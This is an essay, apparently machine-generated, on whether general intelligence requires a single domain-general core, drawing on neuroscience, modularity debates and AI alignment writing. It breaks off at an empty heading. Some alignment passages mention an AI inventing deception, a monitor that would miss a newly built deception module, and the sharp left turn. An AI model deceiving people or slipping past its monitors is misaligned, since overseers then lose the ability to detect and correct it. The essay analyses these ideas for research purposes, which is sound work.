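# Whether general intelligence needs a domain-general core, and what that means for AI agency

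## What the question asks and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated subjects, including ones that neither evolution nor a programmer prepared the learner for. Humans are the standard example. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what produces it. Some think it depends on a single mechanism that performs the same function in every subject. Others think enough specialised mechanisms can produce it if they are suitably connected. They also disagree about whether a generally intelligent system must pursue goals. The answer affects whether AI systems will come to pursue goals as they gain general ability, or whether the two will develop separately.

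Someone planning a move to a new city for a job has to add up rents and deposits, read a lease, judge from a map whether the commute is bearable, picture the sofa going up the stairs, and guess whether the landlord is honest. A different specialised ability might handle each of these tasks. But suppose the employer brings the start date forward by three weeks. Now the lease must begin earlier, two rents overlap, the extra rent uses up the money for the deposit, a cheaper flat further out becomes attractive, and she has to think about the commute again. It is harder to say which specialised ability would handle this change. Something has to carry a fact about the calendar into the arithmetic and from there into the map reading, and drop the steps that no longer matter.

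In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) describe thought in similar terms, as simpler steps combined to reach an overall goal. They cite many earlier theorists who held that any system capable of this needs a flexible control structure to select, modify and assemble each step as needed. The mover evidently has a control structure in some sense. The dispute is over whether that structure is one thing, and whether it could consist of further specialists.

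### The intuition under test

The intuition is that no number of narrow modules can add up to a general, goal-directed system. Ruthenis (2023) states it at length in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, using the example of a language model pictured as a tree of problem-solving modules. Near the bottom, one module identifies the name of a variable. Above it are modules for arithmetic equations, then equations of any kind, then mathematical reasoning, with neighbouring trees for physics or literary analysis. Given a prompt that sets "vulpnftj" to −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the tree fills in the variable's name and value and returns 2, although the word almost certainly never served as a variable in the training data.

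With enough modules, such a tree could handle nearly any prompt. Ruthenis argues that it would still adapt only in ways fixed beforehand, because nothing in it can build a module it doesn't already have. A general system would need an algorithm that can quickly work out how to do well in an unfamiliar environment. Learning facts about the environment would not be enough. In the comments on the essay, Ruthenis imagines a system that builds a completely new region of its world model but cannot use it, because the heuristics that choose its actions are a separate part of its cognition.

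Working out how to do well requires something to do well at, so the algorithm takes an objective as an input every time it runs. Ruthenis concludes that goal-directedness is "inextricable from general intelligence".

That makes two claims, one about structure and one about goals, and the link between them is weaker than it first appears. Ruthenis accepts that the objective can be anything and need not stay fixed, so a system could serve a different objective each time it is called and be general without having any lasting goal of its own.

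### Four things called a core

"Core" can mean a brain network, an algorithm, a learning rule or a statistical factor, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Assem and colleagues use "core" to mean a network of brain areas. They used scans of 449 adults doing memory, reasoning and arithmetic tasks to identify ten areas in each hemisphere that responded most strongly across all three and had strong connections with one another. This shows where activity occurs, but not whether those areas run one procedure for every task or many different ones.

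Ruthenis uses "core" to mean an algorithm, which could in principle be spread through the whole system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how little location reveals about algorithms. They simulated the chip from an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that those transistors are specific to that game. The chip can run any game because it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The 1,560 transistors that all three games need are a core in one sense, but a list of them would not reveal this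 cycle.

A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes a system. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, is a single rule that works for every subject. In Ruthenis's picture, it also fills a language model with narrow modules. So a general learning rule can produce a system that contains no general algorithm. Conversely, a programmer could write a general planning algorithm by hand and give it no means of learning.

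The statistical factor is the general factor, or g. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g summarises those positive correlations. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. A core that was identical in everybody would contribute nothing to g, however indispensable it was. The correlations could also arise without a core, and psychologists have several rival explanations of them. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, argues by analogy that someone building the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up, not whether a "Fly-Q" explains why some pigeons turn more tightly than others. The entry counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, but finds the gap between humans and chimpanzees much stronger evidence. That seems right, though the gap does not show how many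 mechanisms produce it.

### Two senses of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the strict sense of "module" in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks. A module handles a narrow subject matter, runs automatically, works fast (in half a second or less), keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness, gives fairly shallow outputs, occupies fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth and most important mark is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the measurement.

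If modules are like that, the intuition is close to true by definition, because a part closed to outside information cannot use a new start date when choosing a flat. Fodor himself denied that the central systems behind belief and practical reasoning are modular.

Most defenders of a thoroughly modular mind use a weaker definition of a module. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module as a functionally specialised mechanism that evolved to do a particular job on particular kinds of input. It may have wide access to information elsewhere in the mind, and it need not be fast or automatic. The paper applies the term to mechanisms ranging from edge detectors in vision to a working-memory buffer. This definition is so broad that a general planner might also count as a module, one whose job is planning, and then the claim that modules are enough would no longer rule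 out a core.

A part of a system is a module if it does one kind of processing and if injury or redesign can alter it while leaving the rest mostly as it was. A part is domain-general if the system uses it for many unrelated kinds of task, such as arithmetic, spatial puzzles and planning. A core is a single domain-general mechanism without which the system could not be generally intelligent. On these definitions a core could itself be a module, and the intuition concerns only narrow modules.

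### Fluid intelligence and agency

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems for which earlier learning is of little help. Psychologists usually measure it with non-verbal puzzles such as Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the figure that completes a grid of geometric shapes. It differs from g, which is a quantity computed from scores on many tests rather than an ability. Fluid intelligence is closer to what Ruthenis has in mind, though naming an ability does not explain what produces it. According to *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, researchers still dispute whether fluid intelligence is one ability or a cluster of them.

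Agency is choosing actions because of their expected effect on a goal. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds goal-directed behaviour in all seven of the leading definitions it compares. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test, which is roughly that a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. Suppose the removal firm starts charging by the hour instead of by the box. The mover passes the test because she repacks into more boxes that are quicker to carry, while her printed checklist fails it because it stays the same.

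Agency does not require generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans how to win, but it considers only legal moves. To use the LessWrong entry's example, it could never decide to phone its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep. It is much less clear whether generality can exist without agency.

Coherent agency also requires the same goals to govern action across situations and over long stretches of work. Someone who rejects a flat on Monday because of the commute, then signs for it on Thursday because the rent is attractive, acts for a reason on both days but is not very coherent. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, treats coherence as one of six components of agency, alongside self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale and flexibility, so a system might have plenty of one and little of another. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats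 robust pursuit of coherent goals across many environments as a reason to ascribe agency more readily.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put a number on something related. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a wrong result, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. On a programming task with a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a model that never passes has an error of 1, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9 even though it is the better model. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many it makes, and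 a low value does not prove coherent agency. A broken calculator that always gives the same wrong sum scores 0 even though it has no goals.

### What imaging and brain damage can show

Functional brain imaging typically compares activity during a hard task with activity during an easier one. In one comparison that Assem and colleagues used, volunteers watched for a fixed target picture in the easier version and for any picture that matched the one shown two places earlier in the harder version. Areas that respond more to the harder version are involved in the task, but people may be able to do the task without them.

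To show that a brain region is necessary for a function, researchers have to interfere with the region or study people in whom illness or injury has damaged it. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) write in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that lesion studies have the advantage of identifying regions "necessary for (not just involved in)" a function. They also acknowledge limits. Strokes follow the blood supply, so they often damage neighbouring regions together, and researchers then cannot tell the regions' roles apart. When a function depends on several scattered regions, those regions are also hard to identify, because each patient who loses the function through damage to one region counts as statistical evidence against the others. If a domain-general core were a widely distributed network, a lesion study could easily miss it.

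A clear loss still needs interpreting. Here are some invented scores, on tests where healthy people average 100:

| Patient | Mental arithmetic | Map reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 92 |
| C | 20 | 35 |

Patient A can still do arithmetic but has lost map reading. This alone does little to show that the two tasks use separate systems. Both may use one system, with map reading demanding more of it, so that mild damage affects map reading first. Patient C is better at map reading than arithmetic, but A outscores C on both tests. One system can still explain both patients if arithmetic survives mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while map reading suffers early and then declines slowly.

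Patient B's results are hard to explain with a single system. If both tasks relied on one shared resource, B's arithmetic would suggest more damage to it than A has, but B's map reading would suggest less. No single level of damage could produce both results. Patients A and B therefore form a double dissociation, and they show the cross-over between patients that Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, regards as crucial, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice.

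Davies also describes a real pair of patients, HM and KF. In the dominant 1960s model of memory, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fitted this model. After surgery on his temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF did not fit it, being able to recall only the first of two digits yet learning new material normally. When Shallice first heard of the case, he called it "theoretically impossible". It showed that information could bypass a stage that had looked indispensable. A claim that some brain region is indispensable to general intelligence could be wrong in the same way.

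A double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks have nothing in common, though. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who has the reverse problem. These cases don't show that humans have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Similarly, arithmetic and map reading could share a large core and differ only in small additional components. Damage that lowers performance on many unrelated tasks at once would be better evidence for a core, but even that is ambiguous because, as Davies points out, one injury can destroy two separate systems that lie side by side.

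### Three positions

The core view is that one domain-general mechanism makes a system generally intelligent, and that a system without it has only a collection of skills. The specialised-parts view is that enough modules exchanging information can produce general intelligence without such a mechanism. The learning-or-coordination view is that generality comes from how a system learns or how its parts work together, so looking for a general part is a mistake.

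They part on these points:

- What deals with a new problem. It could be a mechanism that devises a method on the spot, existing modules in a new combination, or a learning process that builds an ability the system lacked.
- What damage should do. If there is a core, losing it should impair reasoning in every subject. Specialised parts should fail more patchily. If coordination is what counts, cutting the connections between healthy parts could do as much harm as destroying one of them.
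- Whether goals come with generality. Ruthenis's version of the core view makes them inseparable. The other two positions leave room for a system that can learn almost anything and pursues nothing for long.
- When to expect coherent agency in AI. If Ruthenis is right, it should come with the core, possibly quite suddenly. Otherwise it may depend on training and on how builders connect the parts, and could turn up in some kinds of work well before others.

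## The case that general intelligence needs a core

The fullest argument for the core view comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis attributes the view to three researchers in that field, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, but warns that they may disagree with this way of framing it. Combining the essay with their own writings gives an argument in five steps:

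1. The world is too big to fit inside any mind, so an agent has to think in simplified concepts, and new subjects need new ones.
2. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, works only on concepts of a kind it already handles, so a fixed stock of heuristics cannot use a truly new concept.
3. A system that copes with new subjects must therefore have a procedure that takes any model of a situation and any goal, and returns a plan.
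4. That procedure cannot run without a goal.
5. Generality and goal-directedness are therefore the same algorithm.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, and this section uses "generality" in that sense. Optimisation means steering events towards an outcome, and efficiency rules out endless trial and error. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both could work across the two domains by using a honeycomb structure to strengthen a dam.

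### Why fixed heuristics might run out

Ruthenis argues that any mind smaller than its world has to group things, as people do when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. Ruthenis also argues that the mind cannot know beforehand how the resulting objects will behave. A ball, for example, obeys different rules from its particles, and knowing grammar tells a writer little about how stories work. A mind that could model only a fixed range of objects would therefore eventually meet one it could not handle.

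Besides acquiring a new concept, a mind needs something that puts it to use. An animal that tries a strange fruit learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time. But imagine a woman who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses. Someone tells her the rules and gives her an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily, and not mainly by rehearsing games in her head. She would see at once from the rules that the centre square is valuable.

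The example is weaker than it looks. Ruthenis points out that a language model's success at a new game would prove little, since the game might closely resemble games in its training data. The same caution applies to the woman, who has probably played other board games and knows to look for squares that lie on many lines. cfoster0, Ruthenis's most persistent critic in the essay's comments, adds that nobody can explain a game's rules to an animal. An animal's failure may therefore show only that it lacks language.

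The argument also doesn't show that fixed heuristics could never be enough. Ruthenis accepts that there may be a limited number of truly different kinds of problem, in which case a large enough collection of heuristics would cover them all. Commenting in September 2025 on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis imagines an infinite flowchart that gives the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would behave exactly like a general intelligence without being built like one. An enormous but finite flowchart would only approximate this behavior, and a smaller one would do so much less accurately. The claim is therefore that fixed heuristics are prohibitively inefficient, and how inefficient they are is an empirical question.

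### A planner that accepts any goal

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) gives the clearest account of what could do better. Wentworth describes the work of a man called Benito, who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for the website LessWrong. Benito did most such jobs only once, but Wentworth, who was one of his users, could tell that he did them decently. Wentworth infers that people have some general ability to solve problems, and he calls the planning part of it general-purpose search. It takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal.

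Importantly, such a search is retargetable, meaning the same procedure will work towards a different goal if given one. This lets it break a problem into subproblems. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, changing only the destination.

Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialised, so a general planner seems to need a new set for every job. Wentworth argues that a general method can generate them. The best-understood method is problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. For example, someone with a crowded diary who needs groceries first looks only for a free hour. They can choose a shop later because there are plenty, but they should plan to get home before the frozen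 food melts.

Route-finding in a maze shows the same thing in numbers. A standard method called A* explores first the position with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance already travelled and h is an estimate of the distance left. Ignoring the walls gives a usable h, the length of a straight line to the exit. A position 6 metres along with 4 metres left scores 10, so the program tries it before one that is 3 metres along with 9 metres left, which scores 12. Nobody had to supply a special rule for this maze.

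Wentworth expects training to produce planners like this in AI systems. If a method needs few of a network's internal numbers, the rest can vary freely, so more settings of the network carry out that method and training is more likely to find one. A network that faces varied problems should then end up with a few general pieces rather than many specialized ones. Ivan Vendrov objects in the comments that developers can shrink a model like GPT-3 only to about half its size before it gets much worse, which suggests that most of its numbers matter. Lucius Bushnaq replies that half of them being free would already be a lot. Vendrov still rejects the compactness argument, but says that the existence of general heuristic-generators moved him substantially towards expecting search of this kind.

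I think Wentworth shows that a general planner is possible and that training might favour one, but he does not show that generality comes from a single mechanism. By his own account, planning is one part of general problem-solving, alongside gathering information, building models, carrying out plans and noticing when they need to change, and each part needs a general version. Relaxation also depends on choosing well which constraints to ignore, and another commenter, Leon Lang, suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in that choice.

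### Whether generality is all or nothing

Ruthenis also holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and offers two analogies for this. The first is Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A system that falls just short can't do this at any speed. Ruthenis argues that human thought meets this standard because a person with pen and paper can model any mathematical object, and a poor memory only makes the work harder. The second analogy is probability theory, in which a few simple requirements on sound reasoning under uncertainty lead to a single set of rules, and a reasoner who breaks them goes badly wrong. There may likewise be only one way to be generally intelligent.

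These examples show that some abilities are all-or-nothing and that some problems have one correct solution, but not that intelligence is such an ability or problem. cfoster0 also points out that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which even computers with a single type of instruction can clear. Ordinary computers cleared it long ago and have run planning programs for decades. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general planner, plans using every computable model of its surroundings. As far as cfoster0 knows, approximations to AIXI have brought no gains to match their generality. The useful advances came from methods suited to particular problems.

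Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is a prerequisite that lets a system form any concept, but that the system also needs a planner that can use any concepts it forms. The planner is useful only when it can draw on a rich world model and many heuristics. If a simple planner had worked by itself, researchers would have written one by hand last century.

This reply keeps the threshold but makes it much less important. If a planner achieves little until the system has learned a great deal, ability may rise gradually as the system learns. Another commenter accepts that universality is binary but still expects no jump, because the heuristics beneath it become more general by degrees. Ruthenis answers that a system past the threshold can build new concepts from its earlier ones without waiting for outside feedback. That could speed up progress, but, as the commenter says, AI already helps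 researchers build better AI, and it is unclear why the new loop should be much stronger than that one.

A sudden rise in ability wouldn't prove that a core had formed, either. In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Carl Shulman suggests that making fewer errors per step could have disproportionate effects on long chains of reasoning. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A system that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes 37 per cent of such tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right finishes 90 per cent. The second system looks different in kind, but it may use the same mechanism and make fewer mistakes.

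The best evidence for a threshold is still the gap between humans and other animals. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), notes that humans far exceed every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, although evolution never selected humans for building rockets. cfoster0 explains the gap by language and culture, which let people pool what they learn over generations. Ruthenis regards this as the same explanation, since language and culture would require the ability that other animals lack. Otherwise, many more species should have something like early human culture. But Ruthenis also says that people spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers after their brains reached modern size. Aircraft are therefore better evidence of accumulated culture than of any change in the brain. A small difference that started culture would fit the evidence as well as a core would.

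### Compact or composite

The LessWrong writer DragonGod distinguishes two hypotheses in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*. If general intelligence is compact, a single procedure that is not a collection of narrower ones works efficiently on real-world problems. If it is composite, a general system selects or creates narrow procedures for particular kinds of problem and combines their results. A compact system that got better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting elections, while a composite one might have to learn about elections separately. AI progress would be slower if intelligence is composite, because improvement in one subject would help little with others.

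DragonGod favours the composite hypothesis, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on others. However, almost all possible problems have no pattern to exploit, while the real world is full of patterns. A compact planner could therefore do well on every problem anybody meets, even if it did badly on random ones. DragonGod accepts that the force of the theorems depends on how much structure reality has, and gives more weight to human learning, because people who practise the piano or chess seem to develop dedicated circuits for it.

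One commenter adds a third possibility, a system that needs special-purpose processes but can create them as needed. DragonGod replies that this is mostly what the composite hypothesis meant. It is also very close to the core Ruthenis describes, a "heuristics generator". A mind could therefore do nearly all its work with narrow procedures and still depend on one mechanism that creates them.

How that mechanism works remains in dispute. The player who finds a good opening after an hour's thought seems to use something fast that reasons from the rules. A pianist's circuits take years of practice to form, and a general learning rule could build them without any planner. The core view requires the fast kind of mechanism, and the same one has to work in every subject. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky offered as evidence that humans have a visual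 cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Ngo saw a bias toward the core view, because people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. The lack of a car design cortex shows that people design cars with abilities that evolved for something else, but not that they use only one such ability.

### Whether a planner has goals of its own

Wentworth's planner needs a goal every time it runs, because a plan has to be for something. But Ruthenis accepts that the goal can change from one run to the next. The planner also needs no goal between runs, just as a route-finder has no destination between journeys.

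For a goal to last, something must store it, keep giving it to the planner, check the results and prevent other goals from taking over. Wentworth's list puts carrying out and revising plans outside the search itself. Ruthenis defines general intelligence to include staying on track across environments, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to show. As it stands, the argument supports agency in each act of planning but doesn't explain coherent agency.

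To illustrate the difference, Ngo imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It becomes very good at understanding the data, but when left running for a month it forgets what it is doing, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that such limits might not hold, since one language model trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) later handled about 4,000. That is a fair warning about memory, but remembering a goal for longer is different from continuing to pursue it.

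Yudkowsky drew a looser link between mathematical ability and agency than Ruthenis does. Human mathematicians constantly set themselves goals, proving one result on the way to another, and he thought an AI would need at least an outer search to direct its efforts. But he thought someone could plausibly build a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic". In a later exchange with Ngo, he accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ends, so such a proof would not be evidence against his version of the view. Ruthenis holds that a system able to invent a new field of mathematics must be able to form and use new concepts, and so already has what it needs to invent deception.

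These objections don't rule out a more modest claim, that if a planner accepts any goal, a harmless use of it differs very little from a dangerous one. Yudkowsky compares this to training a system to drive red cars, which will also make it good at driving blue ones, even if it never does so. He would therefore want to know whether a system that solves science problems has "a little goal-oriented mind" inside it, a phrase from *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*. Such a mind might have no goals beyond the problem it was given, but a developer could still turn it into an agent with little effort by connecting it to a memory and a standing instruction.

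### What the view implies for AI

If generality is a single mechanism, researchers should not expect AI systems to acquire it gradually. Ruthenis allows for a delay between the mechanism's appearance and its visible effects. A new core might have little computing power, run only occasionally, give way to older heuristics or be bad at directing itself. The system would then act much like one without a core.

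Researchers could easily miss a weak core. Suppose they train an AI only on what people knew up to a certain date and ask it to reproduce later discoveries. If the interval is short, the AI may succeed just by combining known ideas that no single person had put together. If the interval is long, only a genius could succeed, so an AI with a weak core would fail. Ruthenis suggests testing the AI on an obscure branch of mathematics in which the steps are small but the total distance is large, so that it would have to keep reusing its own inventions. This seems a sensible test. Without something like it, the view that general intelligence needs a core is hard to refute, because a weak core and no core look the same. Soares admits a similar problem. He says most of the warning evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

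If researchers miss a weak core, they may aim safety methods at the wrong thing. For example, a monitor that recognises a model's existing deception module would miss a new one that the core had built to do the same job. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities carry over to situations far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. He thinks that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think effectively, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards human ones. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI will be and how closely people will supervise it.

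Ruthenis also fears that the weak stage could end almost immediately because of an "agency overhang", a gap between how capable AI systems have become and how little their training has taught them to pursue goals. In 2023 language models had vast knowledge and computing power but, on Ruthenis's account, no core. Once developers learned how to encourage one, the core would have far more of both than it needed. It might then go from barely general to far beyond human level within a few steps of a single training run.

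That can happen only if agency depends on a missing ingredient that can immediately use everything the model has already learned. If developers instead add agency piece by piece, by training models on longer and longer tasks, they use up the overhang gradually. Another commenter on the 2023 essay expected something like this, with language models gaining tools and a memory and slowly becoming general, while reasoning in language that people could read.

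Ruthenis has since kept the theory but changed the forecast. *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that bigger language models will bring nothing paradigm-shifting, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) will not generalise much beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check. Later models have cast doubt on both predictions. In the September 2025 comment under Zvi's post, Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models do not run the algorithms of a general intelligence and are not on a "sliding scale" towards it. Ruthenis compared them to Cyc, a project that spent 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years entering about 30 million pieces of knowledge into a computer by hand, in the hope that it would eventually start learning by itself.

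But in the same comment Ruthenis gives about a 20 per cent chance that language models will transform the world anyway, or even destroy humanity, as good enough approximations of general intelligence. In 2023 Ruthenis had written that a system without general intelligence could not be truly transformative. If an approximation can be transformative, the absence of a core is no longer a reason to expect an AI to be harmless, and Ruthenis agrees that policy should be largely the same in either case.

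## The case that specialised parts are enough

If systems without a domain-general core could approximate general intelligence well enough to transform the world, the human mind might be such a system too, a large and well-connected collection of specialised parts. Philosophers call this view massive modularity. It holds that modules carry out even reasoning, planning and deciding, which Fodor thought were not modular. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed it in 1994 and later called it "an extremist thesis".

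Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a version of this case in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind made of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. In his example, a child stacks blocks because one process switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on the pile. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of these processes and their connections, not from any single principle. Eric Drexler later described advanced AI as a large set of separate services, which applies a similar idea to whole systems.

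### What evolution would favour

The best-known argument for massive modularity comes from evolution. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, point out that natural selection tends to produce specialised organs, such as a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons. When two problems need different solutions, a mechanism that handles both has to compromise. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They climb a tree when they hear the leopard call, look up or dive into a bush when they hear the eagle call, and stand and search the grass when they hear the snake call. A single alarm for all three predators would not tell them which response to make.

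Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. Part of their case is that success means different things in different areas of life. A general learner might somehow discover that avoiding sex with relatives improves its evolutionary fitness. It might then conclude that it should avoid relatives altogether, and so fail to help them.

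Many of the effects that matter also take generations to appear. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread only if it follows the rule

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both measured in reproductive success), and r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 3 units and bring him 4. Half of 4 is 2, which is less than 3, so selection favours women who refuse. But it also favours brothers who press for help whenever half their sister's cost is less than their own gain, and here 1.5 is less than 4. It favours mothers who press for it whenever the plain cost is less than the plain benefit, and 3 is less than 4. Her family would therefore teach her the wrong rule, and nothing she could observe in her lifetime would correct it.

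Their remaining argument is about combinatorial explosion, the way options multiply as a problem grows. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans. A mechanism with no built-in way to pick out the relevant ones would have to evaluate them all.

The arguments about incest and Hamilton's rule are about motivation. They show that evolution had to give people many separate goals, or ways of generating them, because nobody could work those goals out from experience. It doesn't follow that evolution also had to supply a separate way of pursuing each goal. One planner of the kind Wentworth describes could serve both a desire to help a brother and a desire for food, in which case generality and goals would have different origins.

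Combinatorial explosion rules out a planner that knows nothing, but the core view doesn't propose one, since Wentworth and Ruthenis both expect a planner to rely on heuristics. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be domain-general, as long as specialised ones surround them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Richard Samuels, who suggests that a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices. Such a mind would have all the specialised knowledge that evolution could provide, and it might still have a core.

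Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection could not have favoured a general mechanism for its usefulness on unfamiliar problems, because selection has no foresight and can respond only to problems that ancestors actually met. But if each generation had to deal with plants, animals or rivals that its parents had never seen, then unfamiliarity was itself a recurring problem, and selection could favour a general way of coping with it. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* makes the related, tentative suggestion that several connected selection pressures acting at once might produce fairly general-purpose mechanisms.

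### Carruthers's three arguments

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the fullest defence of massive modularity in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), where he also tries to show how a massively modular mind could be flexible and creative. Like most defenders of the view, he allows modules to use information from elsewhere in the mind. Experiments that rewire animals' brains count against modules fixed at birth, but his view requires only that genes guide how modules develop.

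The argument from design starts with how evolution works:

1. Evolution builds complex living systems in small steps.
2. It can do this only if the systems consist of parts that it can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex living system.
4. So the human mind probably consists of modules.

The second premise is too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, evolution cannot change the number of lungs independently of other traits, because having two lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. The sizes of different brain areas also seem to be linked. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best design, and that even if it were, this would not show that the mind evolved that way.

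The argument from animals is shorter:

1. Animal minds consist of modules.
2. Human minds developed from animal minds in small steps.
3. So human minds probably consist of modules too.

Even if the first premise is true, a long series of small steps can remove a feature that no single step removes, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Defenders of a core think something like this happened between apes and humans, so they can accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

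Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004), considers an argument from computation perhaps the most important. In its later form it runs:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Every mental computation has to finish with limited time and energy.
3. A system can manage that only if some of the information in the mind is out of its reach.
4. So every system in the mind is closed off from some information.
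5. So the mind probably consists of modules.

The third premise rests on a confusion between the information a system can access and the information it actually uses. A librarian with a key to every room can answer a question by fetching only two books. The last step is also doubtful, because a system could lack access to some information without being a module.

In 2004 Carruthers also drew support from AI, writing that nearly everyone in the field took modular designs for granted and that large neural networks without local representations had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Neither point supports his case any longer, because a language model is largely one network and can discuss contract law and solve equations.

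None of this shows that the mind isn't modular. Cuffaro (2008), in *Nativist Models of the Mind*, finds no conclusive argument against either a massively modular mind or a domain-general one, which seems right about the arguments from evolution and computation. Fodor's objections are more specific because they concern things people evidently do.

### Beliefs that bear on everything

A man comes home to find his back door open and thinks of burglars. Then he remembers that his daughter has a key, that there was a strong wind, and that the lock has been sticking since he painted the frame. Nothing marked these facts beforehand as relevant to burglary. Fodor thought that all belief works like this, and that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else, just as botany might one day constrain astronomy.

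Fodor also thought that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. The idea that a neighbour forced the door explains the evidence, but to accept it the man would have to give up much of what he thinks about the neighbour. To decide whether to accept it, he has to consider many of his beliefs together. A module that has access only to its own inputs cannot do this, so Fodor concluded that the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

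Carruthers replies that Fodor took science as his model, and that science is a public activity and a poor guide to how an individual mind works. This reply has some merit, since individual scientists can easily miss connections between subjects. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Fodor's argument only requires ordinary thought to be fairly global, and the example of the man at the back door shows that it is. The better reply is that modules can be open to outside information. Fodor's objection then works against a mind made of closed modules, but not against Carruthers's version.

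The objection doesn't support a core either. Fodor believed that nobody understood how any mechanism could carry out global reasoning. Defenders of a core and defenders of modules both have to explain how the mind finds the fact about the daughter's key among thousands of irrelevant ones.

### The input problem

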